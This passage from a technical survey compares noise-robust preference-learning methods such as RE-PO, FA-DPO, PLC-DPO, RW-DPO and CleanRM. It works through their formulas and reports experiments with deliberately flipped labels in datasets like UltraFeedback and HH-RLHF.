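In RE-PO, training favors the recorded label whenever the annotator's estimated reliability η is above one half, because w is then always larger than σ(h). At h = −5 and η = 0.9, for example, w exceeds σ(h) by 0.05. The formula therefore does not support the RE-PO paper's claim that training turns towards the opposite preference as w approaches 0, as long as η is above one half. RE-PO reverses labels only when η falls below one half, and then it reverses all of that annotator's labels.

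RE-PO could treat someone with unusual tastes as unreliable. If the model confidently predicts the majority's preferences and an annotator disagrees with it on 60% of pairs, the annotator's estimated reliability will settle near 40%. RE-PO would then train against everything this person chose.

Cao and colleagues prove that η converges to the annotator's true reliability if the model's predictions already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels.

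#### Flip probability by features

In FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues predict the flip probability of a pair x with a logistic regression:

ε(x) = σ(ω · f(x) + ω₀).

The features f(x) are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities, and of their DPO scores. After a warm-up for the regression, training alternates between updating its coefficients ω and updating the language model. The push on the margin is

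(1 − 2ε(x))σ(h)(1 − σ(h)) / [ε(x) + (1 − 2ε(x))σ(h)].

At h = 0, this is 0.40 for a flip probability of 10%, 0 for 50%, and −0.30 for 80%. FA-DPO can therefore cancel a pair's effect or reverse it. Because the regression pools evidence from similar pairs, FA-DPO can reverse a label even when the model's preference matches it.

The choice of features limits which biases the regression can describe. Xu and colleagues use absolute differences so that the order of the responses doesn't matter. The regression can therefore learn that raters make more errors when lengths differ greatly, but not that a length bias causes errors only when the longer response is worse. Suppose that raters always pick the longer of two responses with very different lengths, and that the longer one is better half the time. Even with perfect knowledge of the true preferences, the best estimate of ε for these pairs is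 50%. The pairs would then have no effect on FA-DPO's training, even though half of them are labeled correctly.

Xu and colleagues show that their loss recovers the true preferences if the flip probabilities are right, and that the regression converges quickly to the right flip probabilities if the predicted preferences are right. When both are unknown, neither result guarantees that alternating between the two estimates will lead to the true preferences and flip probabilities.

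### PLC-DPO: clean, flip or tie

PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, adds ties as a third possibility. For each pair, a training step works as follows:

1. Standardize the margin as z = (h − μ) / s, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of recent margins.
2. Compute a score for each state. The clean score is log π_clean + z/τ_dir, the flip score is log π_flip − z/τ_dir, and the tie score is log π_tie − |z|/τ_tie. The constants π are starting weights for the states, and the constants τ set how strongly the margin affects the scores.
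3. Exponentiate the scores and divide by their sum to get three weights, q_clean, q_flip and q_tie, which add up to 1.
4. Train on the mixed loss q_clean[−log σ(h)] + q_flip[−log σ(−h)] + q_tie log(1 + e^|h|).

A warm-up period and a confidence gate keep the method close to ordinary DPO early in training and on pairs where no state dominates.

The clean part of the loss favors the recorded label, and the flip part favors the opposite label. The tie part equals the larger of the other two losses, so it pulls the margin between the two scores towards zero from either side. PLC-DPO can therefore reverse a pair's label or neutralize the pair. Cho and colleagues describe the q values as routing weights, not as calibrated probabilities that a label is clean, flipped or tied.

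Because step 1 subtracts the mean margin, the formula can treat a pair as flipped even though the model agrees with its label. Training raises most margins, so the mean becomes positive, and a pair with a positive but below-average margin gets a negative z. Suppose the mean margin is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. A pair whose responses score equally, h = 0, then has z = −2. With illustrative starting weights of 0.8 for clean and 0.1 each for flip and tie, and both τ constants set to 1, this pair gets a flip weight of 86% and a tie weight of only 2%, so the formula mostly reverses the label of a pair that the model scores as a tie. The tie score is highest for pairs with an average margin, which is 2 in this example, so the model clearly favors the chosen response in those pairs.

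### RW-DPO: a reliability weight with a penalty

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair its own reliability weight w between 0 and 1. This w is a parameter that the method estimates, unlike the calculated probability of the same name in RE-PO. The recorded label has probability

wσ(h) + (1 − w)σ(−h).

At w = 1, this is ordinary DPO. At w = 1/2, the probability is one half whatever the model predicts, so the pair has no effect. At w = 0, the model trains on the reversed label.

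If RW-DPO could choose these weights freely, it would set w = 1 for every label that the model agrees with and w = 0 for every label that it contradicts. The data would then repeat the model's own predictions. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for departing from w = 1. With u = −log w, the penalty is

λu − u²/(2a) for u up to aλ, and aλ²/2 above that.

The penalty rises steeply at first, which keeps most weights at exactly 1. It then levels off, so the penalty for complete reversal is finite. Two settings control this shape. The cut c, which sets λ = e^c − 1, determines how strong a contradiction must be before w changes. The penalty is flat when w is below the saturation weight, e^(−aλ).

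The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a model with ordinary DPO and set every w to 1.
2. Divide each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' spread, without subtracting the mean, to get z. A negative z therefore always means that the model contradicts the label.
3. Set w = 1 for every pair with z ≥ 0. For a pair with a negative z, compute v = max(λ + (log w)/a, 0) from its current weight, and replace w with v / [(1 + v)(1 − e^(−|z|))], capped at 1.
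4. Continue DPO training with the new weights, then return to step 2.

On the first pass, v equals λ, and the formula lowers w only if z is below −c. With c = 1, a pair at z = −2 gets w = 0.73. If the spread is 1, so that h is also −2, its push falls from 0.88 to 0.15. The lower weight also reduces v, so later passes can lower w further.

The saturation weight determines how far repeated updates can lower a pair's weight w. With c = 1 and a saturation weight of 0.3, they eventually reverse any pair whose z stays below −1.87. With c = 1 and a saturation weight of 0.005, no w falls below 0.61. Luo and colleagues used c = 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005 in their language-model experiments, which kept every w at 0.54 or above, so RW-DPO reversed no labels in those runs. This cautious setting was reasonable because at most half of the pairs RW-DPO flagged there had deliberately flipped labels.

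The table lists what each method can do to a pair.

| Method | Discard | Reverse | Neutralize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-loss selection, co-teaching | Yes | No | No |
| ROPO | Yes | No | No |
| RIME | Yes | Yes, at very large losses | No |
| R3M | No | No | No, it only caps the push |
| RE-PO | No | Only if the annotator's estimated reliability is below 50% | Only if it is exactly 50% |
| FA-DPO | No | Yes, if the predicted flip probability is above 50% | Yes, if it is 50% |
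| PLC-DPO | No | Yes | Yes, by pulling the scores together |
| RW-DPO | No | Yes, with a high enough saturation weight | Yes, at w = 1/2 |

### How much one label can reveal

Most preference pairs have a single label, and Luo and colleagues calculate how well that label can reveal a flip under ideal conditions. Suppose that the true score difference d is known and that, before seeing the label, a flip is as likely as no flip. Here a flip means that something reversed the rater's honest answer. The best rule is to call the label a flip if it favors the lower-scored response. This rule fails whenever the honest answer would have favored that response, so its error rate is

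1 / (1 + e^|d|).

The error is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. These errors come from honest variation in judgment, so a more accurate model cannot remove them.

Flips are usually less common than this even split assumes. If 20% of labels are flips, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a label against the better response is one of them:

0.2σ(d) / [0.2σ(d) + 0.8σ(−d)], with d taken as positive.

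The probability that a contradicted label is a flip is 40% at a gap of 1 and 83% at a gap of 3. Reversing every contradicted label at a gap of 1 would therefore undo three honest choices for every two flips it corrected. The probability passes 50% only when the gap exceeds log 4, or about 1.4. Below that, the best guess for every pair is that nobody flipped the label, even though one label in five is a flip. A uniform gap of 0.68 would produce the disagreement rate in the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, and at that gap only a third of contradicted labels would be flips.

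One annotation per pair is not enough to tell reliably which ambiguous pairs are mislabeled. Adding more pairs does not help, because their labels are uncertain too. Luo and colleagues show that all the flips among n pairs can be identified if the score gap between the two responses is slightly larger than log n in every pair. If the gaps stay bounded on a fixed share of the pairs, identifying all the flips becomes impossible as n grows. For the roughly 61,000 training pairs in UltraFeedback, log n is about 11. At that gap, an honest rater would choose the lower-scored response about once in 60,000 comparisons.

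Information from outside the label can make it easier to tell whether the label is wrong. If a pair had a feature associated with a flip rate of 60% instead of 20%, a contradicted label at a gap of 1 would have an 80% probability of being flipped. FA-DPO looks for such features, but it has to estimate their flip rates from the same labels and the model's own predictions.

Ambiguous pairs also provide most of the information about how strong preferences are, because when one response is clearly better, nearly every honest label favors it, whether the score gap is 5 or 10. Luo and colleagues point out that flipped labels on ambiguous pairs look like ordinary variation and distort the estimated scale under any method.

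### When the first fit points the wrong way

For pairs with clear winners, Luo and colleagues prove a stronger result than the one for R3M. It allows a fixed share of labels to be flipped, however large the dataset grows. Their theorem assumes that each pair's margin is a weighted sum of its features. As the dataset grows, RW-DPO finds the right direction for the weights, and the share of flips it misses shrinks to zero.

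The theorem assumes that true preferences become steadily more clear-cut as the dataset grows, so that the share of ambiguous pairs shrinks toward zero. It covers a fixed number of passes and does not show that further passes improve the direction. It also does not apply to the settings in the language-model experiments.

The most important condition is that the direction of the first DPO fit approaches the true one as the dataset grows. Luo and colleagues expect this when flips are random and the features are spread symmetrically, because random flips shrink the margins without favoring a different direction. But if the flips depend on a feature, even a minority of them can turn the first fit away from the true direction.

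Their counterexample is easy to picture with two features, the differences in quality and length between the two responses. Suppose the pairs are spread evenly in all directions on these two scales. The better response is always the one with higher quality, but raters choose the one with the higher sum of quality and length. Their rule is at a 45° angle to the correct one, so the two rules disagree on 45/180, or a quarter, of the pairs.

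A quarter of the labels are wrong, but every label fits the raters' rule. DPO learns that rule, so no margin is negative and RW-DPO leaves every weight at 1. RE-PO would estimate the raters' reliability at close to 100%. However many pairs small-loss selection discarded, the rest would still fit the wrong rule.

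## Experiments with planted label errors

The formulas predict how each method responds to a wrong label, but they rest on assumptions that no real network meets exactly. To test the predictions, researchers plant errors by reversing some labels. Because they know which pairs they flipped, they can check both the trained model and the method's corrections.

### Random flips

Luo and colleagues compared five methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model already fine-tuned on chat conversations. They randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, trained for two passes over the data, and ran each setup with three random seeds. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. For PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, they used one setting each across all flip rates, and they chose RW-DPO's setting from a trial run with 20% of labels flipped.

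A reward model, which can make mistakes, compared each model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of DPO trained on the unaltered labels. A win rate of 50% means a model did as well as DPO trained without planted flips. The last column gives the share of held-out pairs that each model ranked in the same order as their unaltered labels.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | Accuracy, 30% flips |
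|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% | 66.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 64.3% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% | 61.2% |

The win rates of cDPO, DPO and rDPO rank as the push calculations suggest, since flips have the largest share of the push under cDPO's label smoothing and the smallest under rDPO's unbiased correction. cDPO did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, even though it had the true rate. rDPO recovered most of the win rate that DPO lost at 10% flips but only about a third of it at 30%, where the corrected loss function is much noisier.

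PLC-DPO and RW-DPO stayed between 52% and 56% throughout. RW-DPO's apparent improvement with more flips is no larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points at 30%.

These flat curves depend on the second pass through the data. After one pass, and against the same reference, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 48.5% without planted flips to 32.6% with 30% of labels flipped, and RW-DPO's fell from 48.8% to 31.6%. Plain DPO's win rate fell less, from 37.8% to 26.4%. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both use the margins of the model being trained, and Luo and colleagues found that the second pass made those margins more informative about flips.

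Cho and colleagues found more resistance to flipped labels in their own test of PLC-DPO, which used a single pass. They started from the same model but trained on the full UltraFeedback training set, which has about three times as many pairs, so their one pass contained more updates than the two passes above. On the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark, PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on unaltered labels in 66.9% of comparisons when 5% of its own training labels were flipped, and in 61.9% when 30% were. Against the same baseline, ROPO won 55.6% and 56.9%, while Dr. DPO fell from 51.3% to 33.8% and RE-PO from 46.9% to 38.8%. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points because the benchmark is small, so at 30% flips PLC-DPO's lead over Dr. DPO and RE-PO is clear, but its lead over ROPO is uncertain.

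The poor results of Dr. DPO and RE-PO are surprising, because both reduce the influence of labels that contradict the model. A likely reason is that Cho and colleagues set β to 0.01, which makes every margin ten times smaller than β = 0.1 would. Suppose training has moved the log-probability difference by 50 against a label. With β = 0.1, the margin is −5, and forward correction with ε = 0.1 gives the label a 6% chance of being right. With β = 0.01, the margin is −0.5 and the chance is still 85%, so the method hardly discounts the label. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO first divide the margins by their spread, which removes the effect of β.

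PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did less well on held-out accuracy than on win rate. If they had recovered the original preferences, they should have ranked the unaltered held-out pairs well, but they had the lowest accuracy at 30% flips. cDPO had the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate. The accuracy of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO also fell as flips increased, from 64.0% and 65.1% respectively with no planted flips, although their win rates held steady. Accuracy counts a marginal preference as much as a clear one, so it is not a better measure of a language model's answers than win rate. But it does measure whether the model learned the original labels, and neither method beat plain DPO on it.

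### Do the corrections land on the flips?

A method that repairs labels should change the flipped pairs more than the others. Luo and colleagues measured this as the weight that each method placed on the reversed label. On average, PLC-DPO placed 10–12% of its weight there and RW-DPO placed 3–5%. The table shows how much of that weight fell on planted flips. It also shows how many of the pairs that RW-DPO flagged, meaning those it weighted below 1, were planted flips.

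| Planted flips | PLC-DPO's correction on flips | RW-DPO's correction on flips | RW-DPO's flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 50% |

If a method chose pairs at random, the share of its correction that fell on flipped pairs would equal the flip rate. PLC-DPO's share matched the flip rate, so it targeted flips no better than chance. RW-DPO's share was 1.7 to 2.6 times the flip rate, a real but weak signal. It flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the correctly labeled ones, and the remaining flipped pairs kept their full weight.

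Cho and colleagues report much better detection for PLC-DPO. With 20% of labels reversed, the flip weight separated reversed pairs from the rest with an AUROC of 0.731, where 0.5 is chance. The weight averaged 0.473 on the reversed pairs and 0.197 on the others. Those averages imply that about 38% of the total flip weight fell on the 20% of pairs with reversed labels, close to the 43% that Luo and colleagues found for RW-DPO.

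The two teams used different measures. AUROC depends only on how the flip weights rank the pairs, while Luo and colleagues multiplied the flip weight by PLC-DPO's confidence gate and compared the resulting amounts of correction. This difference probably explains little of the gap, since a flip weight that ranked pairs well would normally also produce more correction on the flipped pairs.

The timing of the weight calculation may matter more. Cho and colleagues accumulated the weights during training, before the model had learned each pair's label. Luo and colleagues had no record of PLC-DPO's weights during training, so they recalculated them from the final model, which had trained on every flipped pair twice. Once a model has partly memorized a flipped label, its prediction no longer contradicts that label. RW-DPO's weights came from the second pass, after only one exposure, so the comparison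 between the two methods favors RW-DPO.

The models may also differ. Luo and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, while Cho and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B in the tests they report alongside the 0.731 figure. The larger model's margins may be more accurate.

Cho and colleagues also tested detection on the 7-billion-parameter model by reversing the labels of "hard" pairs, and PLC-DPO did worse in this second test. The AUROC was 0.293 at a 5% flip rate, 0.368 at 10%, 0.493 at 20% and 0.592 at 30%. Values below 0.5 mean that the reversed pairs tended to get less flip weight than the untouched ones. This could happen if hard pairs are those whose original labels the model tends to contradict, because reversing those labels makes them agree with the model.

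Cho and colleagues emphasize instead that the average flip weight rose with the flip rate, from 0.265 to 0.470. This shows that the weights respond to the amount of noise in the dataset, but not that they identify the noisy pairs. When 30% of the labels were flipped, PLC-DPO gave the "flip" state the largest weight for half of all pairs. Because PLC-DPO subtracts the average margin before it evaluates a pair, a large share of the data will always look contradictory.

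### Gains on data without planted flips

Both methods also beat DPO without planted flips, by 3 to 4 points after two passes and about 11 points after one. UltraFeedback contains some natural errors, and correcting these may account for part of the lead. But PLC-DPO matched RW-DPO's win rate even though, by Luo and colleagues' measure, its corrections missed the planted flips, and both methods ranked held-out pairs less accurately than DPO.

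Part of the gain plausibly comes from regularization, a general change in how the model trains regardless of which labels are wrong, though neither team tested this. Ordinary label smoothing can't be the mechanism, because cDPO, which uses it, came last. The methods may also simply move the model further from its starting point. A second training pass alone raised DPO from 37.8% to 50%, so more training helped in this setup, and Luo and colleagues note that lowering the weight of contradicted pairs makes the remaining margins grow.

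When Cho and colleagues removed PLC-DPO's ability to reverse labels and trained on unaltered UltraFeedback, its average win rate over four benchmarks dropped from 59.0% to 51.6%. Reversal evidently helps, but this ablation doesn't show whether it does so by correcting natural errors. A useful control would give the same weights to randomly chosen pairs. If the win rate stayed the same, the gain would not come from finding flipped labels.

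### When filtering removes good labels

ROPO can help on one dataset and do serious harm on another. Cho and colleagues trained six methods on four datasets and compared each with DPO trained on the same data. On UltraFeedback, ROPO averaged a win rate of 59.6%, close to PLC-DPO's 60.7%. On Nectar, which they describe as comparatively clean, it averaged 34.6%, and its worst single result was 12.7%. It also did badly on HH-Golden (39.0%), a dataset whose chosen responses were rewritten to be higher quality.

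By default, ROPO discards the 20% of pairs with the largest losses. If nearly all the labels are right, most of the discarded pairs are correctly labeled ones that the model has not yet learned. Results with planted flips support this explanation. On Nectar with Qwen2.5-7B, ROPO's average over three benchmarks, measured against DPO trained on the same data, was 25.9% without planted flips, 56.5% with 20% of labels flipped and 69.3% with 30% flipped. Part of this rise is due to the flips making DPO worse.

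Clean labels don't fully explain the results, however, because ROPO did well on UltraFeedback, which also has few obvious errors. On Nectar, ROPO averaged 26% with Qwen2.5-7B but 48% with Llama-3-8B. Besides discarding pairs, ROPO changes the loss and generates new responses, so these results don't isolate the effect of discarding.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues do isolate it. Each pair had 10 or 50 numerical features, its true margin was a weighted sum of them, and the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model. The error was the distance between the learned and the true weights, as a fraction of the true weights' size. With no flipped labels, it was 0.16 for the standard loss, 0.18 for RW-DPO, 0.31 for forward correction, 0.45 for the unbiased correction and 0.72 for a method that discards the pairs with the largest losses.

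As in the earlier trimming example, the discarded pairs were ones where annotators honestly chose the lower-scored response, and losing them makes the fitted weights too large. RW-DPO avoids most of this error because it leaves most pairs at full weight.

### Planted ties

PLC-DPO includes a loss designed for ties, so Cho and colleagues also tested it with planted ties. They replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores, and chose the "better" response at random. Averaged over three benchmarks, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 58.3% with no planted ties, 59.7% with 10% and 68.5% with 30%. The win rate of RE-PO, which has no separate state for ties, rose from 46.8% to 51.6%.

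PLC-DPO evidently tolerates ties better than DPO, but it hardly identifies them as ties. Cho and colleagues used a model trained on unaltered data to calculate the weights for the dataset with 30% ties. The tie weight averaged 0.094 on planted ties and 0.084 on other pairs, with an AUROC of 0.619. The flip weight detected planted ties better, averaging 0.194 on them and 0.127 on other pairs, with an AUROC of 0.659. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a pair with a margin of zero looked like a flip because most other margins were positive.

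A tie does little damage if the method splits its weight between the two directions, even if it doesn't classify the pair as a tie. In the run with 5% planted ties, the clean weight minus the flip weight was 4.5 times smaller on ties than on other pairs, so ties pushed the model only weakly in either direction. Removing the tie state from PLC-DPO lowered its average win rate on unaltered UltraFeedback only from 59.0% to 57.6%.

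Human judgments in MultiPref gave a similar result. The tie weight averaged 0.081 on 4,413 pairs where the annotators were unanimous, 0.090 on 4,774 where they differed, and 0.100 on 1,274 where a tie was the most common answer. These averages rise in the expected order, and with so many pairs the differences are statistically clear. But PLC-DPO gave ties only a tenth of the weight even where a tie was the most common answer.

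### Flips that follow a feature

Random flips are the easier case, because they leave the direction of the learned preferences roughly correct. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random flips, the weights learned with the standard loss differed from the true weights by an average angle of about 22°. The best of the other methods reduced this by only half a degree. The other methods improved mainly on the standard loss's estimates of how strong the preferences were.

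The researchers then tied the flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, as if raters misjudged pairs with a certain trait. This changed little when the features had symmetric, bell-shaped distributions. When the features were skewed, the flips turned the learned direction away from the true one. Correct labels would have given an angle of 8.8° in every column of the table.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
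|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 15.9° | 24.3° | 37.0° | 58.2° |
| Unbiased correction | 15.9° | 24.5° | 37.1° | 58.2° |
| Forward correction | 14.3° | 22.1° | 35.9° | 58.5° |
| PLC-DPO | 14.6° | 22.6° | 36.3° | 58.8° |
| RW-DPO | 13.9° | 21.5° | 35.8° | 58.6° |

RW-DPO removed 28% of the extra angle at a 10% flip rate, 18% at 20%, 4% at 30% and none at 40%. Its advantage over forward correction, which assumes a single flip rate for all pairs, was never more than about half a degree. Methods that judge labels by a first fit can correct little once the flips have skewed that fit.

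Even these gains required tuning data that real projects may not have. Luo and colleagues chose every method's settings on a fifth of the pairs with the planted flips removed. In the simulation with 10% random flips, the setting they used for RW-DPO in the language-model test gave a higher relative error (0.41) than the standard loss (0.36).

RW-DPO did much better when the flips fell only on pairs with a clear winner, as might happen with careless clicks. When every flipped pair had a true margin of at least 3.5, it flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correctly labeled pairs. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips, but also 15% of the correctly labeled pairs. Discarding the pairs with the largest losses worked about as well as RW-DPO here, removing 94% of the flips and 0.4% of the correctly labeled pairs. The kind of error therefore mattered more than the choice between RW-DPO and discarding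 high-loss pairs.

Experiments with language models show the same weakness when flips follow response length. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH data after flipping labels to favor shorter responses. Dr. DPO ranked test pairs less accurately than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above. If the model has begun to learn that shorter is better, Dr. DPO gives more weight to the flipped labels that fit this rule and less to the correct labels that contradict it.

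The method that they propose, GAPO, degraded more slowly and had the highest accuracy at every flip rate. It doesn't use the margin itself to judge a pair. For each batch, it shifts the model's parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest, then measures how far each pair's margin drops. If the drop is Γ, the pair's weight is

βσ(γ − βΓ),

where β and γ are constants. Pairs whose margins fall sharply therefore have less influence on training.

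Flips were overrepresented among the pairs with the lowest weights, although the reason isn't obvious from the formula. Roughly, Γ is large when a pair's gradient is large and points the same way as the batch average. Correct labels should agree with that average more often than flips do.

An experiment with randomly flipped labels on a larger model, Mistral-7B, suggests that much of GAPO's advantage is unrelated to noise. GAPO builds on SimPO. When trained on unaltered UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B scored 35.7% with GAPO and 32.1% with SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that adjusts for length. With 20% of labels flipped, the scores were 27.8% and 25.1%, so GAPO's lead shrank from 3.6 points to 2.7. Dr. DPO scored 27.4% at the same noise level, 0.4 points below GAPO.

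### Noisy-label methods on single responses

The broadest tests of methods from image classification come from two reward-modeling papers that use good-or-bad labels on single responses instead of comparisons between pairs. Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses, measuring similarity by the distance between embeddings from an existing reward model. It then leaves out a share of examples that fit their neighbors badly. That share is set with Cleanlab's noise estimate, although such estimates varied widely in Pan and colleagues' audit.

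The SelectiveRM paper converted the ratings in three datasets to binary labels, reversed 20% of the labels in each class, and used R² to measure how well each method predicted unaltered test labels. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.087 without a correction, 0.116 with forward correction, 0.119 with co-teaching and 0.308 with SelectiveRM. Because the planted errors depended only on the class, the experiment mainly tests resistance to random noise, although the paper presents SelectiveRM as a remedy for errors that depend on the response.

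#### CleanRM

A follow-up by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, does test errors that depend on the response. It also supplies the outside information that the mathematics calls for, a small set of labels known to be correct. The training procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside 5% of the training examples with their original labels, and plant errors in the rest.
2. Train a network to predict two error rates for each response x: μ(x), the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and ν(x), the chance of the opposite error.
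3. Use these rates to convert each noisy label r, which is 0 or 1, into (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν). Adjust the network until the converted labels match the clean labels of responses with similar embeddings.
4. Train the reward model with the unbiased correction, using each response's own two rates.

The conversion in step 3 is correct on average. Suppose μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.1, so that a label of 1 becomes 1.5 and a label of 0 becomes −0.17. A good response gets the value 1.5 in 70% of cases and −0.17 in the other 30%, which averages to 1, while the average for a bad response is 0.

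For individual labels, the matching step is harder to justify. A label of 1 always converts to at least 1, and a label of 0 to at most 0, so conversion can't bring a flipped label closer to its clean neighbors. If matching simply minimized the distance between converted and clean labels, the best choice would be μ = 0 for a label of 1 and ν = 0 for a label of 0. Pan and colleagues rescale the distances within each batch, which changes this calculation. But their theorem assumes a match between whole distributions and doesn't resolve the problem, so the case for the method is mainly experimental.

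To plant the errors, the researchers trained a separate reward model on the clean labels and used it only to create the noise. The chance of flipping a label depended on the model's predicted probability for that response, scaled to a set average in each class. They tested twenty noisy-label methods, some with access to the clean 5% and some without. The table gives R² for a selection of these methods and for two reduced versions of CleanRM. TrainRef was the strongest competing method with access to the clean set.

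| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| Co-teaching | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| Unbiased correction, one global rate | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Forward correction, rates per response | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
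| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Replacing one global rate with a rate for each response brought the largest improvement, from 0.100 to 0.343 on HelpSteer. Even with clean labels, three other loss-correction methods scored between 0.076 and 0.119 on HelpSteer, well below SelectiveRM, which had no clean labels.

CleanRM needed few clean labels. On UltraFeedback, the benefit leveled off at about 60% of the reserved set, or 3% of the training data. The better reward models also produced safer language models. Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 for safety on HarmBench's jailbreak prompts when trained against the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

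The dramatic figures for HelpSteer are partly due to the use of single responses. The reported errors imply that only about 10% of its test labels belong to the rarer class. If 20% of the labels in each class are flipped, as in the SelectiveRM experiment, then out of 1,000 responses, 80 keep a correct rare label and 180 get a false one, so more than two-thirds of the rare labels are wrong. Preference pairs don't have this problem, because shuffling the two responses makes the classes equally common. PKU-SafeRLHF is a better guide to pairs because its classes are nearly balanced. The gain from rates per response on that dataset was 0.114.

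The planted noise also suits CleanRM, because the flip rates followed a neural reward model's predictions and CleanRM estimates them with another neural network trained on a reward model's embeddings. Human errors may follow patterns that are harder for such a network to learn from so few examples.

Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairs for future work. The formulas would be simpler for pairs, with one flip rate per pair in place of μ and ν. Obtaining clean labels would be harder. In the experiments, the clean labels were the original ones, which were correct by definition. A real project would need experts or repeated annotation, and if the experts shared the raters' preference for long or confident answers, the method would learn to treat that preference as correct.

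## Weighting and selecting real pairs by confidence

In real preference data, unlike data with planted errors, nobody knows which labels are wrong. Researchers have a model score every pair, use the scores to decide how much each pair should count in training, and check whether the trained model performs better.

### Ten reward models vote on each label

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models from Llama-2-7B on the same human labels, changing only the order of the data. They averaged the ten margins for each pair and called the result its preference strength. *Secrets of RLHF* Part II uses the same measure for its target margins.

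In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 comparisons, the average preference strength across the ten models was negative for roughly 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. In one such pair, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one" and the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice. The average for this pair was −5.86, with a standard deviation of 0.75, so the models' scores consistently indicated that the label was backwards.

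To check the votes independently, the researchers asked GPT-4 to label the validation pairs, which the reward models had not trained on. They sorted these pairs by preference strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label in 96% of pairs in the strongest group, 54% in the group nearest zero and 16% in the weakest group. This is good evidence that most labels in the weakest group are wrong, or at least that a capable outside judge would reverse them. But that group is only about 3% of the validation set, and the correction the researchers later tested reversed the labels of the bottom 10% of pairs.

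They also split the training data into tenths by preference strength and trained a separate reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths ranked validation pairs worse than chance, and models trained on the next two performed close to chance. When the labels in the two lowest tenths were reversed, training on them gave the same accuracy as training on normal data.

That result is less informative than the GPT-4 check, because unflipped labels would produce it too. In the earlier example with a true gap of 1 and no flips, training only on the 27% of labels that favor the lower-scored response would teach the model the reverse ranking. Reversing those labels would restore the correct ranking, even though none of them was a mistake.

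### Which treatment helped at which strength

The results of Wang and colleagues support only part of the natural plan, which is to reverse the labels suspected of being flipped, smooth the labels of weak preferences and give strong preferences a target margin.

| Preference strength | Reversal or smoothing | Target margin | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10%, negative | Either one reduced overfitting and sped up learning | Helped less than the combination, after reversal | Best, after reversal |
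| 30–40% from the bottom, weak | Smoothing had almost no effect | Slight improvement | – |
| Top 10%, strongly positive | Smoothing helped early, but accuracy fell later | Slight improvement | Best |

Smoothing thus helped least with the weak preferences, although it seems best suited to them. It was more useful for the strongest pairs, because a reward model trained on them alone overfitted quickly and did not reach the best validation accuracy.

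The smoothing settings are hard to interpret. In the paper's formula, α is the weight on the opposite label, but the researchers set α to 0.8 for the strongest pairs, which would reverse most of the best labels. If α was the weight on the recorded label instead, the values for the weakest pairs, 0.05 and 0.2, would reverse their labels and then smooth them. That reading would fit the earlier calculation, in which mild smoothing barely reduces the push from a label that the model contradicts.

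The combined method, LSAM, trains the reward model towards a probability of σ(μ) for the recorded choice, where μ is the pair's preference strength. At μ = 2 the target is 88%, and at μ = −2 it is 12%, which favors the other response. If someone swapped "chosen" and "rejected" after the ten models had scored the pair, μ would change sign and the loss would stay the same. The recorded label therefore affects training only through its influence on the ten models, and the new model learns to reproduce their average preference. Like using two reward models to select pairs for each other, averaging the ten models does little to correct a bias that the raters share.

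GPT-4 compared each method's model, after reinforcement learning, with one trained on an ordinary reward model, using 100 prompts per test. On harmful prompts, LSAM won 69 comparisons and lost 7, while reversing the suspected flips won 66 and lost 10. Target margins alone won 22 and lost 6, with 72 ties. On helpfulness, LSAM won 24 and lost 16. The researchers suggest that labels on harmful prompts are noisier. HH-RLHF also mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, so the vote may have resolved some conflicts between the two goals in favor of caution, which is more a change of policy than a correction of errors.

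### A small model relabels the data

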